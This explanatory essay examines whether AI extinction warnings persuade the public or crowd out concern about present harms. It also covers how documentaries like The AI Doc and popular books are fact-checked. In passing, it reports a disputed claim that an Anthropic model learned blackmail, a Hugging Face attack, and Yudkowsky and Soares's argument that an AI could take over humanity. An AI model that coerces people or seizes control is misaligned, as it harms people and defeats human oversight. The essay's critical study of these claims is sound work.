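In a hypothetical panel, the share of people who are worried rises from 50% in March to 65% in September among those who saw the film, and from 40% to 52% among those who didn't. Twelve points of the viewers' 15-point rise would probably have happened without the film, and the other three might only reflect their greater interest in news about AI. To separate the film's effect from that of the incidents, researchers would have to pay a randomly chosen half of a panel to watch it.

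The Existential Risk Observatory had the same problem on a smaller scale. Before being shown anything, 6.9% of its participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023. This is a rise of 78%, which the Observatory misreports as 178%. The rise is probably too large to be chance, though the first group included Dutch people and the second was all American. The Observatory suggests that press coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise, and at least 80% of participants in every second-round survey had heard of the chatbot.

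Some of the worry about AI in 2026 is about jobs and data centres rather than extinction. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours, and 49% of all respondents opposed new data centres in their area. People can learn about a data centre by seeing one built nearby, without relying on the media.

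Focus groups give the best glimpse of how a real incident changes an argument's reception. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which a consultancy tested messages about AI risk on liberals and conservatives. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the August sessions, the consultants replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and participants no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

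Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no numbers. The consultants did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and they changed other things between the rounds. For example, the second script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people stupid. By the second round, participants had also been exposed to a few more weeks of news.

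However, most of them had not heard of the attack before the session, so the news can't have frightened them directly. They learned of it from a script that consultants had written to win support for regulation.

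## Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

If extinction warnings do worry some of their audience, that worry may come at the expense of concern about AI's present harms, an idea known as the distraction hypothesis. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticizes told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Scientific American* the same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called for policy based on sound research and complained that too much work on AI comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics.

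Some people who hold this view think the distraction is deliberate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. But AI companies also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserve our full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions.

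The complaint that extinction warnings crowd out present harms is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that extinction might get too much attention because thought experiments about superintelligence make vivid stories that are easy to talk about, even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere.

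The crowding-out hypothesis comes in two forms, and its holders often don't say which they mean. The first is that people who have just read about extinction may worry less about present harms, such as a hiring program that rejects women. The second is that institutions may give those harms less time or money, even if the public worries about them as much as ever, because legislatures have limited days for debate and foundations have limited budgets. Britain's House of Lords was concerned with the second form. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

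### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings crowd out individuals' concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

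In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

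Participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The first experiment asked only about capability, the second only about likelihood and impact, and the third about all three. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
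|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
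| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests, because about three or four hypotheses would pass the usual cut-off of 0.05 by luck even if all were false.

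The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings for present harms also rose, although only one rise is significant after the adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the 0.42-point drop in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly misses significance. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could fairly cite it, but the same participants rated present harms as more likely, and the drop didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so they are consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

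In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to take literally because existential harms threaten humanity's survival. Perhaps people give a high rating to anything that sounds serious.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes carefully concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, saying that Hoes had checked the common claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". Her experiments didn't examine governments or newsrooms, and they tested individuals in only one rather favourable situation.

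### From five headlines to years of coverage

Reading five headlines takes perhaps a minute, so the headline experiments don't help us predict the effect of a film as long as *The AI Doc*. The film could leave people too tired or too frightened to care about a hiring program. Or someone who came to learn about extinction may hear about present harms for the first time from one of the film's critics.

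A deeper problem is that participants all had to rate present harms, which reminded them that such harms exist. In ordinary life, distraction would mostly mean not being reminded. Someone who spends an evening watching a video about extinction doesn't spend it reading about a benefits system that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, though he might call that system a very serious problem if asked. A better test would pay people to follow news about extinction for a month, then ask them what worries them about AI without giving them a list.

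Ratings also let people give everything a high score, even though attention and budgets are limited. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the earlier experiments to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their published test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

Like the experiments on killer robots, this one can't detect an effect that both groups already share. The control group had also lived through the warnings of 2023, which may have lowered everyone's concern about present harms before the study began. The high ratings for those harms suggest that any such drop was modest.

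### Laws, companies and grants

Swoboda and colleagues set out the institutional form as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their proposals at future AI. The second is that these effects distract from real harms. Critics can reject the conclusion by denying that the effects exist, that talk of extinction caused them, or that they distract anyone.

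Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT may explain both the money and the fear of extinction. AI executives are prominent, but tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products, which suggests that executives don't need to issue warnings to gain influence. Companies also talk about present problems. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

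Their evidence on legislation is mostly from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that a politician who hears warnings of catastrophe can still act on present harms. But one of his objections to the vetoed bill was that it overlooked smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. That objection is close to the distraction argument, and it helped stop a safety law. In principle a state can have both kinds of law, but a governor can use either to argue against the other.

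The best example for the view that extinction warnings crowd out present harms is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt mainly with catastrophic ones. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as a climate summit spends more time on warming than on local air pollution. Their reply is reasonable, but discrimination by AI mostly lacks the dedicated laws and agencies that air pollution has had for decades.

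People who doubt that extinction warnings divert funding from work on present harms point to continued support for AI ethics organizations. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, compared with $114,000 a year under a five-year grant from 2021. Leading scientists and executives had signed a public statement on extinction that May, so the warnings evidently didn't end this funding. However, foundations often take months to approve a grant, and Ford may have been considering this one before anyone signed.

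The distraction hypothesis is that there would have been more action on present harms without the warnings, and all these examples of action that happened anyway don't show how much more. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer. He and his co-authors concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive material from training data may reduce present harms and do nothing to prevent extinction, and an engineer who spends a month on it can't spend that month on something else.

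### How much space extinction gets in the news

Newspapers give extinction much less space than critics of extinction warnings might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and sort the dangers described in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Each article reported at least one negative effect of AI and could count in several categories.

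| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. When the researchers checked 1,060 of the model's labels against their own, about 15% were plainly wrong. Paywalls and missing pages also kept them from collecting about three-quarters of the articles they had found. Neither problem seems likely to hide a heavy focus on extinction in the press, unless the paywalled articles were very different.

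But a topic's share of coverage doesn't show whether another topic crowded it out. Discrimination might have appeared in 20% of articles if nobody had warned of extinction, in which case a drop to 13% would be a considerable loss. To find out, someone would have to check whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction surged in the spring of 2023. The figures also give a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20.

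Differences between right-leaning and left-leaning outlets hint at a trade-off. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles and environmental harm in 0.7%, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% for left-leaning outlets. It is more likely that editors at right-leaning outlets weren't very interested in the environment to begin with than that existential risk crowded it out.

### Imagined futures in government policy

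Extinction warnings could still shape policy without dominating newspaper coverage, if policymakers take them seriously. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) centers on the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of the future that an institution adopts and acts on. The paper compares a text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance without restraint; and DAIR, Gebru's research institute, which concentrates on present injustice.

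Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three camps treats the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and that this thinking has entered government policy. Their clearest example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which based regulation on whether a model's training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A rule like this applies to the largest systems, and a small program that rejects loan applicants because of their postcode would fall far below the threshold, however much harm it did.

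In this way, a rule shaped by a picture of the future could plausibly leave out present harms. But the same order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, so the threshold didn't replace those concerns. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else. A resemblance between a manifesto and a law is weak evidence that one led to the other, especially when officials might choose computation because it is easy to measure.

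Their other examples suggest that concern about extinction is one of several influences on policy. They associate the European Union's AI Act with people worried about present harms, and say that Britain's AI Security Institute studies both catastrophic risks and nearer ones such as misuse and bias. President Trump's 2025 executive order on AI treats AI development as a race that America must win, with regulation as a possible obstacle. That idea reduced the influence of both people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination.

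### Which messages make people want to act

Some campaigners who fear extinction think the warnings hold too little of the public's attention to crowd anything out. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead.

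They base this partly on an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, which tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so a typical participant saw each message three or four times. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make someone sign a petition or contact a representative.

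Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last. The results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". It came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings didn't. But it measures only relative strength. A mother might be willing to sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages, but find the ones about children strongest. She would still have to reject something in every question. If she always rejected extinction, it would get a very low score from her even though it had persuaded her. The survey also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition.

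Three messages are not much evidence for judging a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages might have raised the score for extinction too. Even the winning theme, jobs, has a problem, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

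Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. The first explanation also doesn't fit the results well, since weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, yet scored higher than existential risk.

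The third explanation fits better. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect the public. Atomic bombs had destroyed two real cities, and many viewers remembered the Second World War. If this explanation is right, people should take warnings of an AI catastrophe more seriously once something similar has happened on a smaller scale.

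### Starting with jobs and ending with catastrophe

In July and August 2026, Engagious ran focus groups to test a script that combined both kinds of message. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script began with problems people already recognized, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It raised the possibility of AI threatening humanity only later, and ended with proposals for regulation. The consultants expected that starting with familiar worries would earn the speaker enough trust to bring up stranger ones.

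Engagious doesn't say who commissioned the tests, which matters because the script argues for regulation. It also doesn't say how many people took part, but it held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. If each of the two rounds had one group of each kind, with about ten people per group, there were about 80 participants in total. That is enough to find out which lines confuse people, but far too few to estimate how the country would respond.

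The tests support the order of the messages less than Engagious's summary implies, because no group heard about catastrophe first for comparison. Before the first round, the consultants had already planned to move from present to future problems, but the main improvement came when they added the Hugging Face attack to the script, as one would expect if the explanation based on *The Day After* is right.

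Participants didn't treat the two kinds of harm as competing concerns, but the script was written to connect them, so they had little reason to. In the first round, people also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wanted those laws could apparently have left extinction out of the script. Conservatives preferred specific measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, to "more regulation" in general.

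## How documentaries and popular books are checked

Before a documentary or trade book is released, an editor checks that the story holds together, a lawyer looks for anything that could lead to a lawsuit, and an insurer asks for signed paperwork. Most of these reviewers aren't looking for false statements, and often nobody compares each claim with its source unless the filmmaker or author pays for it.

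### What happens to a claim before a film opens

A documentary's claims start in research, when producers read about the subject and talk to possible interviewees off camera. The team behind *The AI Doc* pre-interviewed about 140 people and then filmed more than 40, according to Silverstein's article on the Sundance festival's website, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026). Doubtful claims are easiest to catch at this stage, because one of the 140 may well know what is wrong with them. But the conversations are also auditions, which favor people who speak vividly over people who keep adding qualifications.

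An interviewer can ask for evidence on camera, but Daniel Roher, the co-director who conducted the interviews, often asked for clarity instead. In Focus Features' promotional interview *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, the producer Jonathan Wang called him "a great BS meter" because he stopped people who were being too complex and asked what they meant. That question exposes jargon, but it doesn't catch false statements made in plain English.

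If the producers hire a fact-checker, that person looks for a source for each statement in the edited film. Reported beliefs are still a problem. In *The AI Doc*, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology says that some of his friends in AI risk assessment think their children "won't see high school", according to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*. A checker could phone the friends and confirm that they think so, but that wouldn't test the forecast itself, which is what viewers will remember.

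No professional body requires American documentary makers to take this step. For *Honest Truths* (2009), Patricia Aufderheide, Peter Jaszi and Mridu Chandra interviewed 45 of them about ethics. The filmmakers felt they should not harm vulnerable subjects or betray viewers' trust, but they had no shared written standards and mostly decided case by case.

A lawyer usually sees the film next, because distributors want errors and omissions insurance, which pays out if someone sues over the content. The lawyer checks that participants have signed releases, that the producers are allowed to use the music and archive footage, and that nobody has a good claim for defamation or invasion of privacy. Truth is a defence against defamation, so the lawyer will ask for evidence behind a damaging statement about a named person or company, but examines other statements much less closely.

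In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt disputes three claims in the film *The AI Doc*: that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, that data centres could leave people without drinking water, and that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail someone without being taught. Only the blackmail claim concerns an identifiable company, so a lawyer would have little reason to question the other two, even if both were wrong.

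| Step | What people mainly look for | Does it test truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and pre-interviews | Background, stories and good speakers | Partly |
| Filmed interview | Clear, quotable answers | Only if the interviewer asks for evidence |
| Fact-check, if someone pays for it | A source for each statement | Yes, for statements that have a source |
| Legal and insurance review | Defamation, privacy, copyright and releases | Only where someone could sue |
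| Broadcaster's review, if there is one | Breaches of its code | Partly |

### What a broadcasting code adds

Under the Broadcasting Code of Ofcom, the British media regulator, news must be duly accurate, and other factual programmes must not "materially mislead the audience". Broadcasters should also normally give people a chance to answer serious allegations. Channel 4 must follow this code when it shows its documentary about Geoffrey Hinton in November. *The AI Doc* faced no comparable code in American cinemas. *Ghost in the Machine*, the documentary about eugenics and Silicon Valley, is due this autumn on PBS, the American public broadcaster, whose editorial standards require accuracy.

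The "materially mislead" test is looser than it sounds. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, which denied that human activity was the main cause of climate change. Ofcom ruled in 2008 that the film had treated the government's former chief scientific adviser, the UN's climate panel and an oceanographer who appeared in it unfairly, and that its last part had broken the rules on impartiality. But Ofcom did not find that the film had misled viewers badly enough to cause harm, and it declined to settle the scientific dispute.

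By the same reasoning, Ofcom would probably uphold a complaint about a film that edited Hinton's words to reverse their meaning, but probably not one about a film that overstated or understated the chance of human extinction. Ofcom also rules on complaints after viewers have already seen the programme.

### How the team gathered and cut its interviews

Ted Tremper, a producer of *The AI Doc*, emailed more than 80 leading figures in AI and got six replies. Those six helped him reach others, and eventually the chief executives, according to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. Roher told TheWrap that the pursuit was a "full-court press" and that the team looked for anyone who knew an executive's chief of staff or babysitter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic took part.

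Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Silverstein writes that Elon Musk declined too, but Roher says in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that Musk agreed and then "ghosted us at the last minute". Screen Daily (2026) also reports that Musk first agreed. A fact-checker could settle this small discrepancy with one call to the producers.

The interviews for *The AI Doc* produced some 3,300 pages of transcripts. If the 104-minute film were all interviews, with no animation, narration or family scenes, its transcript would fill about 62 pages, assuming 150 spoken words a minute and 250 words a page. The film could therefore include at most about 2% of what people said. A checker could confirm every word in it without learning whether that 2% fairly represents the rest. That would require reading the transcripts or asking the interviewees.

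Access may also have affected the questions Roher asked. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who admired the film, says in his review that Roher "did not grill the CEOs". He approves, because he thinks Roher lacked the knowledge to ask hard questions and was more likely to get earnest answers by staying friendly. Screen Daily's reviewer wished Roher had asked tougher questions, as he did with the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in an earlier film. The reviewer found Altman measured, and sharper than the film's other advocates for AI. Roher later told Toronto Life that he found Altman's views on how companies are releasing AI "insufficient". Viewers would learn more from hearing him say that to Altman and hearing Altman's reply.

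The film did have many makers who could catch mistakes. Roher told TheWrap that at times 12 people were acting as directors, producers and editors. But most of them wanted to make the same film. Charlie Tyrell, the other director, says in Info-Tech Research Group's *The Most Insidious AI Narrative* that he feels much the same about AI as he did when the project started, though he is better informed and some of his fears have more validation. He may have been right all along, or he may have noticed the evidence that agreed with him. It would help to know which claims the team dropped because its research didn't support them.

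Some filmmakers now use AI in their research as well. Roher told Toronto Life that he uses Anthropic's chatbot Claude, though he didn't say whether he used it for this film. Wang had reason to be careful, because part of what first alarmed him about AI was an AI-written article with credible-looking references that were all fake.

Pictures can mislead too. In POV's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Roher says that passing off AI-generated material as authentic should be taboo, like plagiarism. His team used handmade animation, which viewers won't mistake for real footage.

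### Backers and campaign partners

Three production companies made *The AI Doc*, and Focus Features and Universal distributed it. The film's links to campaigners are the more obvious conflict of interest. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, says in the Focus Features interview that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley", whom he doesn't name in that interview, contacted him the week after the 2023 Oscars. Weiss-Blatt reports that the producers said on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that Harris had approached them. The producers chose the subject after watching *The AI Dilemma*, a presentation from the Center.

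Harris then became one of the film's main voices. Weiss-Blatt argues that the film gradually adopts his position, which lies between those of people who expect doom and people who want to speed AI up. The film ends with a code for viewers to scan. Four days before the film opened, the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026) urged people to take friends and family to see it. The Center's page about the film offers a discussion guide, a policy plan and a campaign to join.

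Harris has no financial stake in the film's success, according to the Associated Press. But Weiss-Blatt reports that the Future of Life Institute gave his Center $500,000 for AI policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers would want to know that Harris, who is in the middle of the film's debate, had funding from one side of it. The grant doesn't make his arguments wrong, and Weiss-Blatt doesn't show that the Center controlled the edit.

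Company access creates the opposite problem. For *The Thinking Game* (2024), Greg Kohs filmed for years inside Google DeepMind and followed Hassabis as his team worked to predict the shapes of proteins. In 2025 the company posted the full film on its YouTube channel. The scientific achievement is real and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, so a fact-checker might find little to correct. But a company is unlikely to promote a film that damages it, and viewers can't see what Kohs had to leave out, if anything.

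Adam Bhala Lough had no access to Sam Altman, so his documentary relies on an AI imitation of him (Fortune, 2026). Lawyers can advise Lough on whether he may use Altman's likeness, but not on whether the real Altman would have given the same answers, which matters more to viewers who want to know what Altman thinks.

### Two opposite charges of false balance

Most critics liked *The AI Doc*. Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews, summarizes their view as "a balanced inquiry". The reviewer for Nonfics, a documentary website, thought all documentaries about social issues need a final act like this one's, which moves beyond both doom and hype to ask what people can do. He added that the film would teach little to anyone already interested in the subject.

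Mowshowitz noticed that people in both camps praised the film, including Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction. Their praise is good evidence that the film let people make their own case, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because people tend to be pleased with an interviewer who doesn't challenge them.

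False balance means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence or the weight of expert opinion is unequal. Weiss-Blatt objects to putting Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) objects instead that the film gives equal credence to chief executives who say the future will be great, without addressing the money they stand to make. Cutting the pessimists to satisfy Weiss-Blatt would strengthen TheWrap's complaint.

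Whether the charge is fair depends on what experts think, and they disagree about the risk of extinction. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, which is far too high to treat the worry as a fringe belief but far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The film could therefore reasonably include the danger, but viewers would be wrong to conclude that Yudkowsky and Verdon each represent half of the profession.

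Weiss-Blatt also wants viewers to know what the interviewees have proposed elsewhere. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, has called for a 20-year pause. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to follow their advice, but it doesn't show that their arguments about the danger are wrong. Introducing Yudkowsky as "author of a Harry Potter fanfic" is itself selective, because he has written about AI for over twenty years.

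Her objection to Leahy's sandwich comparison in the film is stronger. She quotes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "AI is covered by existing laws", such as those against fraud and discrimination. Leahy could answer that these laws mostly govern how people use AI, whereas an inspector can close a dirty kitchen before anyone gets ill. But when the film came out, California already had a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, and the European Union had its AI Act. The comparison works as a complaint about priorities, and a fact-checker would have asked Leahy to present it as one.

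In published interviews, the producers answer the charge of false balance only indirectly. Kwan told Focus Features that they wanted everyone from critics to chief executives so that viewers could see where they agree. He said the film offers viewers a way of thinking about AI and leaves them to decide what to do. Wang said that asking whether AI is good or bad is a mistake, because it is both, and that the real problem is the race to release it. He also wanted the film to "affect social change". That aim is legitimate but hard to reconcile with Kwan's claim that viewers are left to decide, especially as the film ends by asking them to act.

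### A layman's search

Roher appears in the film as what he calls "a proxy for everyone", an expectant father trying to find out whether his son has a future. He panics after hearing frightening predictions, then cheers up when he interviews optimists. Later he hears from people worried about present harms and from the executives. Screen Daily found the result "frustratingly inconclusive", and Engadget warned of whiplash from these shifts. TheWrap thought that even the order of the interviews became a problem because each side talks at length without challenge.

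Mowshowitz considers Roher's habit of being swayed by whoever is in front of him a strength, because Roher doesn't hide it. Mowshowitz also thinks the optimists in the film give almost no reasons except that earlier technology turned out well, and that it is informative to show this. Viewers who already know the arguments can notice how few reasons the optimists give, but the film is meant for newcomers, who may simply share Roher's relief.

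Worried fathers are common enough in AI documentaries to attract mockery. *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026* (anlen and Cizek, 2026), published in the magazine *Documentary*, names no film, but its warning signs include a first-time dad musing about human and artificial intelligence and a former tech giant who regrets everything. The list may help people avoid clichés, but it won't help them spot a false claim, because a film's accuracy doesn't depend on how many of the signs it shows.

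### Who checks a popular book

TheWrap suggested viewers would be better off going to the library, and Engadget recommended Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* for more depth. Books have more room for sources and qualifications than films do, but even a large publisher may not have checked a book's facts.

A typical trade publishing contract requires the author to guarantee that the book is not libellous and to cover some or all of the costs if it is. The publisher provides an editor, who works on the argument and structure, and a copy editor, who may catch a wrong date or an inconsistent name. A lawyer often reads books that make accusations. Checking the remaining facts is usually the author's job, and authors who want professional help normally pay for it, as Emma Copley Eisenberg described in *Esquire* in 2020. Some magazines employ fact-checkers, so a chapter can get more scrutiny as a magazine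 extract than it did in the book.

Naomi Wolf's *Outrages* contained a mistake that comparing the text with its source would not have revealed. In 2019 Wolf told the BBC presenter Matthew Sweet that she had found several dozen executions of men for sodomy in Victorian court records. Sweet pointed out on air that "death recorded", the phrase she had relied on, meant that the judge had spared the prisoner's life. Her American publisher cancelled its edition. Wolf had copied real records correctly, so catching the mistake required knowing what the phrase meant.

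### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

Hao's book contained a similar mistake. She wrote that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the population of Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people. Andy Masley, who writes a newsletter and ran an effective altruism group in Washington, challenged the figure in November 2025. Hao acknowledged the error and issued corrections.

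The claim that Google's data centre would use 1,000 times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents must be wrong. Google's plan allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day. That is 166 litres per resident, a normal amount for one person to use at home. If it were 1,000 times what the residents used, each resident would use only about a sixth of a litre a day, less than a glass of water. The obvious explanation is that someone confused litres with cubic metres, since a cubic metre is 1,000 litres.

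With the unit corrected, the data centre could still have used about as much water as everyone in Cerrillos. The unit mistake was a factor of 1,000, but Techdirt gives the error as a factor of 4,500. That figure matches Masley's estimate that the data centre would use about 0.22 times as much water as the residents (1,000 ÷ 0.22 is about 4,500). The extra factor seems to come from assuming that the data centre would draw only about a fifth of the water it was allowed. That assumption may be right, but it is separate from the unit mistake.

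Weiss-Blatt cites the correction to dispute Hao's statement in *The AI Doc* that people are "potentially" at risk of running out of drinking water. She adds that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, compared with 29 billion for the county's golf courses. These figures give good reason to doubt that data centres threaten water supplies in general. A town could still be at risk, because a small supplier can run short even when the county has plenty of water. To support the claim, Hao would have to name a place and give the capacity of its water system, and a fact-checker would have asked for both.

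Masley, working without an editor or publisher, found the error that Hao's publisher, Penguin Press, had missed. The correction worked because the claim was a number that any reader could recalculate. But a publisher can fix the figure only in later printings, so the error remains in copies already sold.

### What supports *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Most of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't be checked by redoing a calculation. They argue that engineers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, and so can't choose what the systems end up wanting. They mainly compare training to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. They expect AI to develop equally unexpected wants, and they expect a much more capable AI to get what it wants at our expense.

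They support this with parables, some documented cases of AI systems misbehaving, and a fictional account of how an AI named Sable destroys humanity. A companion website answers objections at greater length. A fact-checker could confirm the documented cases but not the conclusion. The Sable story is an illustration, and Yudkowsky himself argued in 2007 that fiction can't be evidence.

Weiss-Blatt says many reviewers found the book unconvincing, but the most useful objections came from people who take the danger seriously. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued that the comparison with evolution is weak because developers can inspect an AI, test it and change its training as they go, which evolution could not do. He also thought the authors moved too quickly from an AI with imperfect values to one that wants to take over. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book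 depends on AI suddenly going from manageable to overwhelming but doesn't properly argue that this will happen. If progress is gradual, people can learn from smaller failures.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even with gradual progress, there must be a first time when an AI could defeat humanity, and that methods which worked on weaker systems may fail then. Whether experience with weaker systems applies to stronger ones is perhaps the most important question in the dispute. A libel lawyer or a copy editor had no reason to raise it. Specialist reviewers of a scientific paper might have demanded an answer before publication, but readers of the book have to find the objections elsewhere.

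### When a judge checked *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth*, the Al Gore film that Harris hoped *The AI Doc* would emulate, is one of the few documentaries a court has examined claim by claim. In 2007 the British government planned to send it to state secondary schools in England. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor from Kent, sued under the Education Act 1996, which forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present opposing views in a balanced way.

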